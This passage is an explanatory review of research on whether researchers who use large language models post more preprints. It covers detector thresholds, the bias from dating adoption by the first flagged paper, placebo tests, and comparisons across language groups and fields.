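The team repeated the analysis with stricter and looser definitions of an LLM-assisted paper. The estimates are given as they appear in the supplement, so 0.362 corresponds to the published 36.2%.

| Alpha threshold | 0.05 | 0.1 (main analysis) | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.371 | 0.362 | 0.325 | 0.297 | 0.201 |
| bioRxiv | 0.598 | 0.529 | 0.417 | 0.330 | 0.158 |
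| SSRN | 0.612 | 0.598 | 0.564 | 0.532 | 0.425 |

All 15 estimates are positive and statistically significant, but their size depends heavily on the threshold. On bioRxiv, raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 removes 70% of the increase. Raising it only to 0.2 lowers the estimate from 0.529 to 0.330, and that threshold would be hard to call unreasonable, since there is no accepted cutoff.

The estimated effect shrinks at higher thresholds, even though the papers that remain show the clearest signs of an LLM and should make any effect easier to see. Kusumegi and colleagues attribute the decline to misclassification. With a threshold of 0.5, an author whose abstracts all score 0.3 becomes a non-adopter, and an author who goes from 0.3 in March to 0.6 in October gets an adoption date seven months late. Both errors make adopters and non-adopters look more alike. The team also saw signs that, at high thresholds,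 output was already rising before the assigned adoption date, as it would if the true date were earlier.

The researchers tested this explanation by removing the doubtful cases. In the strictest version, a paper counts as human-written if its alpha is below 0.1, as LLM-written if it is above 0.5, and as unclear in between. Adopters must have an LLM-written paper and no unclear papers before it, and non-adopters must have no LLM-written or unclear papers. The estimates don't fall under these rules, and are 0.375 on arXiv, 0.637 on bioRxiv and 0.719 on SSRN.

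Renault and colleagues explain the same decline differently. In their view, the false increase from the dating rule shrinks when the detector flags fewer papers, as it does at a high threshold. Removing the unclear papers can't show which explanation is right. As in the main analysis, adopters in that test have no paper scoring above 0.1 before their adoption date, so a false increase caused by this condition would remain about the same size.

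### Changing the detector

The team also tried other ways of finding LLM-assisted papers. They ran GPTZero on a tenth of the arXiv papers that had scored above 0.1, and kept only the adopters whose first LLM-assisted paper GPTZero also classified as probably AI-written. Output still rose after adoption. It also rose when they trained the detector on rewrites by an older GPT-3.5 model or by LLaMA-2, and when they scored the introductions of bioRxiv papers instead of the abstracts, although the increase was slightly smaller with introductions.

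The Biber detector, which agrees only weakly with alpha, also gave slightly smaller increases. On bioRxiv and SSRN, output seemed to jump before the adoption date. The team thinks that Biber misses light LLM use and so dates adoption too late. That is plausible, but output would also jump early if authors became more productive first and started using LLMs afterwards.

### Changing the papers and authors

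Adding the AI papers the team had left out raises the arXiv estimate from 0.362 to 0.476. AI researchers may have benefited more from LLMs, or their field's rapid growth may have inflated the estimate. Two other definitions of an AI paper gave broadly similar results.

Adopters might have posted more papers simply because they joined larger teams. To allow for this, the researchers divided each paper by its number of authors, so a paper with five authors added only 0.2 to each person's count. The increases stayed about the same on all three servers. They also stayed about the same when the researchers counted only papers on which a person was first or last author, the positions that usually indicate a leading role. Larger teams and minor contributions are therefore unlikely to explain much of the result.

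The team treated every co-author of an LLM-assisted paper as an LLM user, which is a harder problem to deal with. In one test, they kept only adopters who were first or last author on their first LLM-assisted paper. In another, they used bioRxiv contribution statements to keep only adopters who had helped write that paper. Both tests gave results similar to the main ones.

But the increase was smaller, at 25.1%, in fields where papers most often have a single author. The team describes the mistakes about co-authors as noise, which normally biases an estimate towards zero, so fields with few co-authors should have shown a larger increase than the others. LLMs may have made less difference in those fields, or the way the study handles co-authors may have inflated the main estimate.

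The team also estimated the increase separately for 148 arXiv fields, placing each author in the field where they had posted most often before 2022. The estimate was positive in 138 fields, including all 86 with at least 200 authors, so a few unusual fields can't be responsible for the overall result. But a flaw in the method would affect every field, so this consistency isn't evidence against such a flaw.

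### What a causal reading would require

The estimate measures the effect of LLMs only if, without them, adopters' output would have changed by the same percentage as non-adopters' output. The fixed effects control only for differences between researchers that stay constant and for changes over time that affect everyone alike. If a researcher wins a grant in 2023, hires two doctoral students and starts using ChatGPT, the estimated effect of LLMs includes any extra papers that resulted from the grant and the students.

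Differences between fields could cause the same error. The month effects in the study's equation are common to all authors on a server, so they can't account for growth in just one field. Computer scientists adopted LLMs much faster than mathematicians. If some area of computer science outside AI was expanding in 2023, part of that growth would be counted as an effect of adoption. The estimates for separate fields don't necessarily solve this, because the supplement doesn't describe giving each field its own monthly trend.

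Kusumegi and colleagues also acknowledge that authors' output may affect when they adopt a language model. For example, a backlog of manuscripts may lead an author to try a chatbot.

Other errors probably make the estimate too small. Preprints are dated after they are written, so an author may have used an LLM for months before being counted as an adopter. Counting those months as pre-adoption hides part of any increase. Undetected LLM use among non-adopters would also make the estimate too small if it raised their output.

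The team is careful about causal claims when discussing limitations, and the *Science* text has "productivity changes" where their posted version has "treatment effects". But the article's opening paragraph still makes the causal claim that using LLMs "accelerates manuscript output".

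## Whether the way adoption is dated creates the increase

The *Science* study dates adoption by an author's first flagged paper. The detector tends to flag prolific authors sooner, so that date depends on the output that the study measures. Renault and colleagues raised this problem, and Kusumegi and colleagues call it stopping-time selection because the papers that the study counts also determine when its "before" period stops. The two teams disagree about how much of the increase it explains.

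### How a false increase arises

Suppose an author posts a steady average of r papers a month, and LLMs do not affect that output. The detector flags each paper with probability p, the flag rate. All papers before the first flag are unflagged by definition, so the average in those months is r(1 − p). After the first flag, the study counts every paper, flagged or not, so the average is r.

Measured output has risen by a factor of 1/(1 − p). If p is 0.25, the factor is 1/0.75, or 1.33, and the author appears 33% more productive without having changed anything. The factor doesn't depend on r, so the false increase is the same percentage for an author who posts two papers a year as for one who posts twenty.

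Unlike in this illustration, papers posted before January 2023 can't count as LLM-assisted in the real study, so the dating method doesn't lower the average for 2022. An author with an adoption date in September 2023 has twelve months at a rate of r and eight at 0.75r before adoption, for an average of 0.9r. The apparent rise from 0.9r to r is only 11%.

Comparing adopters with non-adopters brings the figure back up to 33%. Non-adopters never have a flagged paper, so their average is 0.75r in all 18 months from January 2023. If one of them is randomly assigned September 2023 as an event month, the study records a fall from 0.9r to 0.75r.

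| | Papers a month before September 2023 | Papers a month afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopter | 0.9r | r | +11% |
| Non-adopter | 0.9r | 0.75r | −17% |
| Adopter relative to non-adopter | | | +33% |

Neither the adopters' rise nor the non-adopters' fall is real, and the fall accounts for most of the 33%. The result is the same for any other event month, because the two groups have the same average before that month and differ by a factor of 1 − p after it.

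Even a perfect detector would not solve the problem, because the calculation is the same if authors really do use an LLM for a random quarter of their papers. Renault and colleagues therefore don't accept that the original study's checks with other thresholds and with GPTZero resolve it. Dating adoption by the first paper a detector catches creates the same distortion with any detector, and switching detectors only changes p.

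### The simulation and the placebo tests

Renault and colleagues tested the dating rule by itself in 100 simulations of 10,000 authors each, in which output varied randomly from month to month and LLMs had no effect on it. The estimates stayed near zero when the adoption dates were random. But when adoption was dated from the first flagged paper, at a flag rate of 0.3, output jumped in the adoption month and then settled well above its earlier level. By the formula, this lasting increase is 43%, or 0.357 on the regression's logarithmic scale. The published arXiv estimate is 0.362.

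The economists also rebuilt the arXiv analysis from public records and replaced the detector with rules that can't identify LLM users. Researchers call such tests placebos, after the dummy pills in drug trials. There were four:

- They flagged papers posted after ChatGPT's release at random, with a fixed probability.
- They flagged abstracts containing a neutral word such as "theory", "data" or "from", which people and LLMs use about equally often.
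- They moved the whole analysis to the period from January 2020 to June 2022, before ChatGPT existed.
- They reversed the original rule and flagged abstracts with an alpha below 0.1, which the *Science* study treats as human-written. They added this test for the version that *PNAS* published on 11 August.

Output rose after the false adoption dates in all four tests, by less than the original estimate in some and by more in others. The increases grew with the share of papers that a rule flagged, as the formula predicts, so a common word like "from" produced a larger increase than a rarer one.

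The reversed rule flags more than half of all papers, and the formula gives at least a doubling of output for any rule that does so. If we interpreted this the same way as the original result, we would conclude that authors become far more productive once they post an abstract that doesn't look LLM-written.

These tests are strong evidence that a jump followed by a lasting increase doesn't indicate an LLM effect. Renault and colleagues conclude that the published pattern can't show a productivity gain, even if it is read as a description rather than as cause and effect. They don't conclude that LLMs have no effect on output. The method would produce an increase whether or not LLMs had an effect.

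### How much of the increase is false

The size of the false increase in the *Science* study depends on how often the detector flags a paper. Kusumegi and colleagues report that the detector flagged 14.7% of papers at the main threshold of 0.1 and 5.4% at the stricter threshold of 0.5.

| Flag rate | Where it comes from | False increase from the formula | On the logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
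| 5.4% | Detector, threshold of 0.5 | 6% | 0.056 |
| 14.7% | Detector, threshold of 0.1 | 17% | 0.159 |
| 25% | The invented author above | 33% | 0.288 |
| 30% | The economists' simulation | 43% | 0.357 |

The simulation came so close to the published estimate partly because its flag rate was twice the detector's. At the detector's rate, the formula accounts for less than half of the 0.362.

But the formula assumes that authors post at a constant rate. In practice, they have busy and quiet years, and those who stop posting lower the non-adopters' average further. Flagging papers at random in real data captures these effects too, so Kusumegi and colleagues did this at the same rate as the detector. In the months after adoption, the detector's estimates were higher than the random flag's by an average of 0.119, or about 13% (95% confidence interval 7% to 18%). At the threshold of 0.5, the gap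 was 0.183, or 20% (13% to 28%).

The gap of 0.119 is only a third of the published 0.362, so if the detector's average in this test was close to the published figure, the random flag reproduced the other two thirds. This split is approximate because the team reports only the gap, not the two averages. Still, it is hard to reconcile with their description of the distortion as "small relative to the measured association".

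The team responds that the random flag overstates the distortion. If LLMs did raise output, authors who benefited would post more papers and so collect more random flags, many of them in the months when their output surged. The random flag would then pick up part of the real effect. The team found that actual adopters were 1.3 to 1.5 times as common among the randomly flagged authors as chance would predict. Adopters were still overrepresented when the team compared authors with similar output in 2020 and 2021.

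This argument is reasonable, but the overlap doesn't establish it, because an author who had a busy 2023 for any reason would be more likely to get both kinds of flag. The argument also can't explain the economists' test on the years before ChatGPT, in which the original method still produced an increase even though ChatGPT could have had no effect.

The random flag could also understate the distortion. It falls evenly across authors, while real flags probably cluster on particular authors, because someone who uses an LLM for one abstract is likely to use it for the next. If an author decides in January 2023 to have ChatGPT polish every abstract and posts the next paper in June, the study dates adoption to June and counts January to May as months before adoption. Those months are empty because the detector would probably have flagged any paper posted then, and the study would have dated adoption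 earlier. An evenly spread flag misses most of this effect, so part of the 13% may also come from how adoption is dated.

A second version of the comparison reduces this problem. Kusumegi and colleagues measured output against all the months before adoption, not just the last one. This baseline included months in 2022, when nothing could count as LLM-assisted. They also adjusted the random flag until its jump in the adoption month was as large as the detector's. The gap then shrank to about 0.10 at the main threshold and 0.13 at the stricter one.

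### The four new designs

Kusumegi and colleagues also estimated the association in four ways designed to avoid or cancel the distortion. They ran each on data from before ChatGPT as well, where a sound method should show no association.

#### Separate years for adoption and output

The simplest design uses flags from 2023 to identify adopters, then compares their output in the first half of 2024 with their output in the first half of 2022. Adopters can have flagged papers in either half-year, so the dating rule can't lower the baseline. Output rose by 17.3% at the threshold of 0.1 and by 25.1% at 0.5. The same comparison gave −0.9% and 0.0% on the earlier data, and about zero in a simulation with no LLM effect.

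This is the clearest evidence that the dating rule doesn't create the whole increase. But the design has no comparison group, so the 17.3% includes the effect of anything else that raised arXiv output between 2022 and 2024. Authors with no flagged papers in 2023 would be a poor comparison group, since many of them had none flagged only because they posted little that year.

The timing of the two periods could also bias the comparison. The first half of 2024 is closer to 2023 than the first half of 2022 is, so authors who were in a productive spell in 2023, and therefore more likely to be flagged, would tend to post more in the 2024 period. The near-zero results from before ChatGPT suggest that this bias is small, although the pandemic makes those years an imperfect guide.

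#### A comparison group that can adopt later

The team matched each month's new adopters with authors who had posted the same number of papers that month and had no flagged paper so far. This comparison group includes some authors who got their first flag later, not only authors who never had one. Both groups therefore have only unflagged papers before that month and can have either kind afterwards. If the flag rate is the same in both groups, the false increase appears in both and cancels out.

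The estimate was 0.068, or 7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 5% to 9%. It was positive for adopters in every month the team examined. In the data from before ChatGPT, it was indistinguishable from zero in every month.

Kusumegi and colleagues consider the 7% a lower bound on the association. If LLMs raise output, authors who adopt later will raise the comparison group's average, which makes the estimate too small. But clustered flags would push the estimate up. The author who polished every abstract from January had a gap with no papers before the first flag, and a matched author who didn't use an LLM would have no such gap. Some false increase would remain, so 7% is a cautious estimate, but the true figure could be lower.

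#### Intensity of use without an adoption date

Another design does away with adoption dates. It asks whether authors post more in a quarter when their papers from the previous quarter showed more signs of an LLM:

yᵤ,q = β AIᵤ,q₋₁ + ρᵤ + τ_q + εᵤ,q

Here yᵤ,q is author u's output in quarter q, and AIᵤ,q₋₁ measures LLM use in that author's papers from the previous quarter. As in the original regression, ρᵤ and τ_q are author and time fixed effects, and ε is the remaining error. The team is interested in β, which is positive if more LLM use goes with higher output in the next quarter.

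| Measure of LLM use in the previous quarter | β, main data | β, before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average detector score | 0.103 | −0.086 |
| Share of papers with alpha above 0.1 | 0.031 | −0.023 |
| Share of papers with alpha above 0.5 | 0.071 | −0.101 |

All three coefficients in the main data are highly significant, but none of the coefficients in the data from before ChatGPT is significant. The analysis uses papers from one quarter to predict output in the next, so a busy quarter can't create the association just by giving the detector more papers to flag.

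The word "null" in the team's reply overstates how strong a check the earlier data provide. The coefficients from those data are about as large as the main ones, but negative and imprecise. For the share of papers above 0.5, the reported p-value of 0.15 implies a standard error of about 0.07, so that test could easily have missed a real coefficient of 0.071. The results give no hint of a spurious positive association, but they can't be used to replace the 36.2% because the team warns that the coefficients aren't comparable in scale with its other estimates.

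#### Equal flag rates with different papers

If the dating rule explained the whole increase, the size of the increase would depend only on how many papers were flagged, not on which ones. Kusumegi and colleagues tested this by flagging the same share of papers each month in three ways: those with the highest alphas, those with the lowest, or a random set. They dated adoption by the first flag, as before.

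When each rule flagged only 0.2% of papers, flagging those with the highest alphas gave a larger increase than flagging at random, and flagging those with the lowest alphas gave a smaller one. The gap between highest and lowest was 15.3%, while the formula's false increase at that rate is only about 0.2%. The results from the three rules converged as the team flagged more papers, as expected, because the rules then select many of the same authors. In the data from before ChatGPT, neither high nor low alphas produced a positive estimate.

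This also answers much of the economists' test with reversed flags. Treating human-looking abstracts as LLM-written produces a large increase when the rule flags most papers, but not when it flags as few papers as the rule it replaces. So alpha does provide some information about whose output is rising. The 15.3% compares two extremes, authors with the most LLM-like abstracts and authors with the least LLM-like ones, so it can't be applied to the 14.7% of papers that the original study flagged.

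The team's reply, dated 3 August, answers the version of the comment posted in May. The *PNAS* version, published eight days later, doesn't discuss these new designs.

### Why a stricter threshold lowers the estimate

The arXiv estimate falls from 0.362 to 0.201 at the stricter threshold. Kusumegi and colleagues attributed the fall to misclassified authors, while the economists attributed it to the lower flag rate. According to the formula, the false part of the estimate drops from 0.159 to 0.056, which would explain about two thirds of the fall.

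The random flag set to the detector's rate can separate these explanations, because it shows how large an increase the dating rule alone creates at each threshold. The gap between the detector's estimate and the random flag's grew from 0.119 to 0.183 at the stricter threshold. The gap would be zero at both thresholds if the dating rule created the entire increase, and it should have shrunk if misclassification were the main reason for the decline.

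The confidence intervals overlap, so the gap may not have grown, but there is no sign that it shrank. The estimate from comparing 2022 with 2024 also rises, from 17.3% to 25.1%. The economists' explanation of the decline therefore fits these results better than the original team's. But a gap remains at both thresholds, which is evidence against the economists' stronger claim that the dating rule alone accounts for the result.

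Kusumegi and colleagues now say that the stricter threshold picks up LLM use "most cleanly". That fits their earlier point about misclassification, because a strict rule can miss many users and still be more reliable about those it identifies. The result under the stricter threshold might also mean that heavy LLM users gain more, or that they were already expanding their output.

### Growing authors may adopt more

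None of the new designs addresses the self-selection that the original study acknowledged. If authors whose output is about to rise are more likely to start using an LLM, their extra papers will appear after adoption even if the LLM saves them no time.

Even a weak tendency for authors to adopt LLMs when their output is about to grow could matter. Suppose that LLMs have no effect, that half of all authors are about to increase their output by 20%, and that the other half's output won't change. If 60% of the growing authors adopt and only 30% of the others do, adopters' average output rises by 13% and non-adopters' by 7%. Comparing the two groups would show an increase of about 6%, close to the 7% estimated by the design that includes later adopters in its comparison group.

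Some evidence suggests that researchers who post more preprints also use LLMs more. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) groups computer science papers on arXiv by how many preprints their first authors had posted as first author in 2023. By September 2024, an LLM had modified an estimated 22.9% of the sentences in abstracts by authors with three or more such preprints, compared with 20.0% for the rest. In introductions, the figures were 20.9% and 17.8%.

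These differences are modest, and they are in how much authors post, not how fast their output is growing. The original regression already allows for lasting differences in output between authors. The figures also don't show whether adoption or higher output came first, since some authors may have posted three preprints in 2023 because they were using an LLM. Still, they make it harder to assume that adoption is unrelated to output.

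The tests on data from before ChatGPT can't rule this problem out. In those years, abstracts were flagged only because they happened to resemble LLM prose, and authors whose output was growing had no particular reason to write that way. Once ChatGPT was available, these authors could choose to use it. A method could therefore correctly show no effect in 2021 and still produce a false one in 2023 that was really due to growth.

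Measuring LLM use a quarter before output doesn't solve the problem either. An author whose research group expands in spring may use an LLM on the spring papers and post even more in summer. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, lists the *Science* study among observational findings.

Renault and colleagues recommend recording when people start using AI instead of inferring it from their papers, for example by getting independent usage data from organisations that can supply it. Usage records would remove stopping-time selection, but authors whose output was already rising could still be the first to sign up. To address this, the economists suggest looking for differences in access that researchers didn't choose, such as a university giving an AI tool to some departments before others.

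### What remains of the one-third figure

The new estimates that are easiest to compare with the original are all positive. At the study's main threshold, they are all less than half the published figure.

| Estimate for arXiv | Threshold of 0.1 | Threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, if already converted to a percentage | 36% | 20% |
| Original study, if still on the logarithmic scale | 44% | 22% |
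| Change from early 2022 to early 2024 | 17% | 25% |
| Gap above a random flag, measured from the month before adoption | 13% | 20% |
| Gap above a random flag, measured from all earlier months | 11% | 14% |
| Comparison group that includes later adopters | 7% | – |

These numbers measure different things and have different weaknesses, so averaging them would make little sense. The 17% includes any general growth in posting, and the 7% is probably too low if LLMs do raise output. Together they suggest that authors whose abstracts begin to show signs of an LLM do post more, but that the increase is probably closer to a tenth than a third. For someone who posts 2.4 papers a year, the arXiv average in 2022, an increase of 7% to 17% means one extra paper every two and a half to six years, while an increase of a third would mean one in most years.

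We don't know how much of this smaller increase is due to LLMs. They could account for nearly all of it, or for very little if authors whose output was growing anyway were much more likely to adopt them.

The larger figures for bioRxiv and SSRN depend on the same dating rule, so they are probably inflated too, but the economists rebuilt only the arXiv analysis. Their criticism also applies to the study's comparisons of productivity gains between groups of authors, which use the same adoption dates. It doesn't apply to the finding about complex prose and publication, which comes from comparing individual papers and doesn't require adoption dates.

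## Who gains most, and what other studies of output find

Most leading journals publish in English, so researchers who grew up speaking another language usually need longer to write the same manuscript. An LLM that does part of the writing should save them more time than it saves native speakers. Kusumegi and colleagues therefore predicted that people who need more time and effort to write would gain most from LLMs, and they estimated the increase in output separately for several groups of authors.

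### How much time cheaper writing could save

Suppose a native English speaker and a non-native speaker each spend 400 hours on the research for a paper. Writing it takes the native speaker another 100 hours and the non-native speaker another 200. If an LLM halves the writing time, the native speaker's total falls from 500 hours to 450, which leaves time for 11% more papers. The non-native speaker's total falls from 600 hours to 500, which leaves time for 20% more.

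The same arithmetic limits how much of the study's results faster writing can explain. The largest increase, 89.3%, is for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions who post on bioRxiv. To post that many more papers in the same working hours, they would have to cut the time each paper takes by 47%. Even if LLMs reduced writing time to zero, writing would have to have been nearly half of the work, which is hard to believe of laboratory biology. Authors with a backlog of finished experiments could post papers at this rate for a while, and LLMs may also have sped up coding and analysis. If neither explains the increase, the estimate is probably too high.

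### Guessing authors' language background

Preprint servers don't record authors' native languages, so the team inferred them from names and institutions. One program, ethnicolr2, sorts names into five racial groups and was trained on US census data and Florida voter registrations. Another, ethnicseer, sorts them into 12 ethnicities, such as Chinese, Japanese and English. Each is right about 85% of the time in tests.

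The name classifiers are more accurate for some groups than for others. Ethnicseer does well with Chinese, Japanese and Korean names but is worse at distinguishing English, French and German ones. Ethnicolr2 tends to misclassify people as white, the largest group in its training data. Kusumegi and colleagues argue that this makes the measured gap too small, because misclassified authors who gain a lot from LLMs raise the white group's estimate. That is reasonable, but even a perfect classifier would identify ancestry rather than language, and a physicist named Chen who grew up in California may speak only English.

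The team therefore also classified authors by institution. It counted authors as based in East Asia if at least 80% of their affiliations were in China, Japan or Korea, and as based in an English-speaking country if at least 80% were in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada or Australia. For bioRxiv and SSRN, the team had each author's affiliations. arXiv doesn't require them, so the team assigned every co-author of an arXiv paper the submitter's country. A student in Beijing would be counted as based in the United States if a professor in Boston always submitted the student's papers.

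### Estimates by name and institution

| Authors | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asian names, all institutions | 43.0% | 70.9% | 70.1% |
| Asian names, Asian institutions | 37.7% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Caucasian names, all institutions | 25.7% | 41.5% | 46.5% |
| Caucasian names, English-speaking countries | 23.7% | 40.0% | 46.2% |

These figures come from a caption in the supplement. The article gives 43.0% instead of 37.7% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions who post on arXiv. The caption is probably right, because Kusumegi and colleagues write that working in Asia was associated with an even larger increase on bioRxiv and SSRN, without mentioning arXiv. The 43.0% seems to be the figure for everyone with an East Asian name. If the percentages are unconverted regression coefficients, as the study's main estimates probably are, the 89.3% corresponds to an increase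 of about 144%.

The gap between Asian and Caucasian names is large on all three servers, but it is less clear that writing in a second language explains it. Most researchers in Germany, France and Italy also write in a second language, so if that were the explanation, including them should raise the estimate for Caucasian names well above the estimate for English-speaking countries alone. The estimate rises by only two percentage points on arXiv and by less on the other servers. The full group includes researchers in English-speaking countries, which hides part of the difference, but a large benefit for Europeans should still be visible.

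Comparing authors with Asian names in different countries also tests the team's explanation. On bioRxiv, those in Asia gained significantly more than those in English-speaking countries, but the team doesn't report a significant difference on the other two servers. Neither result is strong evidence, since many researchers with Asian names in the United States moved there as adults and also write in a second language. A separate analysis of 43 countries on arXiv found larger gains where English isn't the native language, which fits the explanation better.

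### Authors with fewer earlier papers

The team also split authors by how many papers they had posted from 2018 to 2021, as a rough measure of experience. The estimates below are regression coefficients, with standard errors in brackets.

| | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer earlier papers | 0.444 (0.015) | 0.570 (0.029) | 0.631 (0.059) |
| More earlier papers | 0.339 (0.009) | 0.520 (0.016) | 0.600 (0.045) |

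Less prolific authors gained slightly more on every server, but the difference was statistically significant only on arXiv. The study's four-paper requirement excluded real newcomers from both groups.

The arXiv difference could also come from the months without a paper between starting to use an LLM and posting the first flagged paper, which the study counts as time before adoption. If authors use ChatGPT to polish every abstract, one who posts six papers a year would have about two such months, and one who posts three papers every two years would have about eight. These months lower the measured output before adoption, so the false increase afterward would be much larger for the less prolific author.

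### Groups that the detector flags more often

The dating rule also creates a larger false increase in groups whose papers are flagged at a higher rate. When Renault and colleagues flagged arXiv papers at random, the average coefficient was 0.16 when they flagged 10% of papers and 0.31 when they flagged 20%. The 0.15 difference is about as large as the arXiv gap between authors with Asian names at Asian institutions (0.377) and authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries (0.237).

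Flag rates may well differ by that much. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) built a classifier to find preprint abstracts that ChatGPT had modified. They estimated that by August 2023 ChatGPT was used in 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from countries where it was legally available. The comparison is approximate, because their detector isn't the one in the *Science* study and many of the countries with legal access aren't English-speaking. Still, a twofold difference in flag rates would be enough to produce the whole arXiv gap even if both groups had gained equally.

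The gaps on bioRxiv and SSRN are about three times as wide. In the arXiv test, even a 30% flag rate gave a coefficient of only 0.44, so unequal flag rates are unlikely to explain all of a gap between 0.40 and 0.89. But the study doesn't report flag rates for each group, and nobody has run the random-flag test on those two servers.

The new designs in Kusumegi and colleagues' 2026 reply avoid the dating problem, but the team didn't use them to compare authors by language, region or experience. The comparison of early 2022 with early 2024 would be the easiest to repeat for each group. Outsiders can't do this with the data the team released, which have codes instead of authors' names and no records of individual papers. For arXiv, they could start from the public records that Renault and colleagues used.

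### Journal articles in the social sciences

Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025), a team at the University of Basel, studied peer-reviewed articles instead of preprints in *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance*. They followed researchers in economics, psychology and other social sciences. In an earlier summary for the website ProMarket, Filimonovic and colleagues reported that adopters published 15% more papers in 2023 and 36% more in 2024, with no fall in quality. They revised the paper in October 2026 with another year of data, and now report increases of 19% for 2023, 42% for 2024 and 72% for 2025.

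To identify LLM users, the team started with 65 words that earlier studies had linked to LLMs, such as "delve" and "tapestry", and kept the 12 whose use had at least tripled between 2021 and 2025. They counted an author as a user if these words made up a larger share of the author's titles and abstracts in 2023–2025 than in 2019–2022. They then matched 53,709 users with the same number of non-users who had similar careers, fields and publication records. Both groups averaged the same number of papers in each year from 2019 to 2022. In 2022 that average was 0.64 papers per person, so a 72% increase is about one extra paper every two years.

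This matching is much stricter than anything in the *Science* study. The design also has no individual adoption dates, so it avoids the exact problem Renault and colleagues identified. But it has a related problem, because authors who publish more after 2022 have more text in which a marker word can appear. Filimonovic and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias their estimate upward.

The bias could be large. Suppose that LLMs have no effect and that nobody used the marker words before 2023. Over the next three years, half of the authors publish one paper each and half publish three, and each paper has a 30% chance of containing a marker word. The method would then classify 30% of the less productive authors as users, but 66% of the more productive ones. Users would average 2.37 papers and non-users 1.66, so users would appear to publish 43% more. Matching on earlier output can't prevent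 this, because the more and less productive authors differ only in what they publish afterwards.

If each paper had a 60% chance of containing a marker word, the false increase would be 74%. Groups that use these words more would therefore seem to gain more, as in the *Science* study. The same bias could help explain why the estimates grow each year. Marker words became more common over the period, so a paper from 2025 was more likely than one from 2023 to get its author classified as a user.

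The team tried many other definitions of a user, and the estimates for 2025 ranged from 52% to 88%. The lowest came from classifying authors only by the papers they wrote alone, while still counting all their papers as output. This weakens the link between output and classification, so if the bias inflates the estimates, this one should be lower. But the group of people is also different, because this version includes only those with single-author papers from both before and after ChatGPT's release. None of the team's tests replaces the marker words with neutral ones, which would show how large an increase the method produces by itself.

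The evidence on quality is also less clear than the earlier summary suggested. The team measures quality by journal prestige, fixed at 2019 levels. Users' average journal prestige rose by about 1% in 2024 and 2025, but it did not change significantly when the team classified authors by their single-author papers. Prestige is a poor guide to whether a particular paper is sound, but there is no sign that the extra articles went mainly to weak journals. Users' output rose by 81% in the top 5% of journals and by 71% in other journals.

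### Who gains most in the social sciences

Filimonovic and colleagues also tested the explanation that language models raise output by making papers easier to write. They grouped authors by the country where they work instead of by name, which avoids the errors of name classifiers. They then compared English-speaking countries with countries whose languages are furthest from English, including China, Japan, Turkey, Finland and Hungary.

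| Group | Estimated increase in 2025 |
|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 57% |
| Countries with languages distant from English | 97% |
| First publication more than seven years ago | 64% |
| First publication within the past seven years | 82% |
| Writing-intensive subfields | 62% |
| Coding-intensive subfields | 97% |

The results for language and experience agree with those in the *Science* study, but this isn't independent confirmation, because both methods exaggerate the gains of groups that use more LLM-style words. Early-career researchers may also adopt new tools sooner.

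Researchers in coding-intensive subfields gained more than those in writing-intensive ones, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that easier writing drives the gains. LLMs may have helped them with code and data analysis as well. The estimate for the coding group is rough because it is based on only 2,122 researchers.

Men and women both gained about 72%. But Filimonovic and colleagues cite a study by Tang and colleagues in which men's output of SSRN preprints grew faster than women's after ChatGPT's release. These findings can both be true because Tang's team compared all men with all women, whether or not they used an LLM. If a larger share of men used one, men's total output would grow faster even with equal gains per user.

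Results for particular groups can also change as a study develops. In the ProMarket summary, gains were larger in economics and psychology than in sociology, but in the revised paper the gains are almost identical across the three broad fields, at 69% to 72%.

### AI as a research method

Hao and colleagues found a much larger figure in their 2026 *Nature* study, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*. Scientists who use AI in their research publish about three times as many papers as those who don't. The study covers AI as a research method, including the machine-learning models scientists used long before ChatGPT. The figure also compares users with non-users instead of estimating a change after adoption, and productive scientists with large laboratories may simply be more likely to use AI.

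Filimonovic and colleagues point out that Hao's team also identified AI users from their publications while measuring output over the same period. A scientist with fifty papers has more chances than one with five to have used AI in at least one, and so to be counted as a user. The threefold difference therefore shares this general problem, though not the specific one with adoption dates, and it isn't evidence that LLMs triple anyone's output.

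### Total papers by region

Bekkerman and colleagues avoid the problem in their output estimates because they don't classify anyone as an LLM user. They analyzed 2.5 million full papers, counting them by region and testing whether growth changed after 2022. The change was clearest in computer science, where the number of papers per year had already been rising everywhere.

| Computer science papers from | Average yearly rise, 2015–2022 | Average yearly rise after 2022 |
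|---|---|---|
| Asia | 1,030 | 4,536 |
| North America | 1,202 | 3,501 |
| Europe | 975 | 2,099 |
| More than one continent | 945 | 2,760 |

Bekkerman and colleagues associate this acceleration with LLMs, and the increase in Asia fits the idea that researchers there gained most. But growth sped up more in North America than in Europe, where far more researchers write in a second language. The boom in AI research probably explains much of the pattern, because these counts include the main AI fields, which the *Science* study left out. Total papers can also rise because more people are publishing, even if each person publishes no more than before.

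Outside computer science, the changes were smaller. Growth in physics sped up significantly in Asia and North America, and growth in mathematics did so only in Asia. In the health sciences, the number of papers from Europe stopped growing after 2022.

This makes very large gains per author harder to believe. By the end of 2025, most biomedical papers showed signs of LLM use. If most authors in the field had become 50% more productive, the number of papers should have jumped in every region. The comparison isn't exact, because the biomedical counts cover open-access articles, and journals may have rejected many of the extra manuscripts. If researchers were joining more teams, each could also be listed on more papers without an equal rise in the total.

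Bekkerman and colleagues think the 2023 surge in biomedical papers from Asia was mainly a recovery from a pandemic slowdown in 2022. The *Science* study includes 2022 in its baseline, and its largest estimate, 89.3%, is for authors at Asian institutions who post biology preprints. That estimate may include some of the recovery if adopters rebounded more strongly than non-adopters.

The analysis gives little evidence that LLMs have changed how researchers collaborate. Teams were already growing in all five disciplines, and they mostly kept growing at the same pace. The main exception was computer science in Asia, where the yearly increase in authors per paper rose from 0.22 to 0.31. Filimonovic and colleagues did find that LLM users had 17% more co-authors in 2025, but those users also published 36% more papers alone.

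### Bans on ChatGPT

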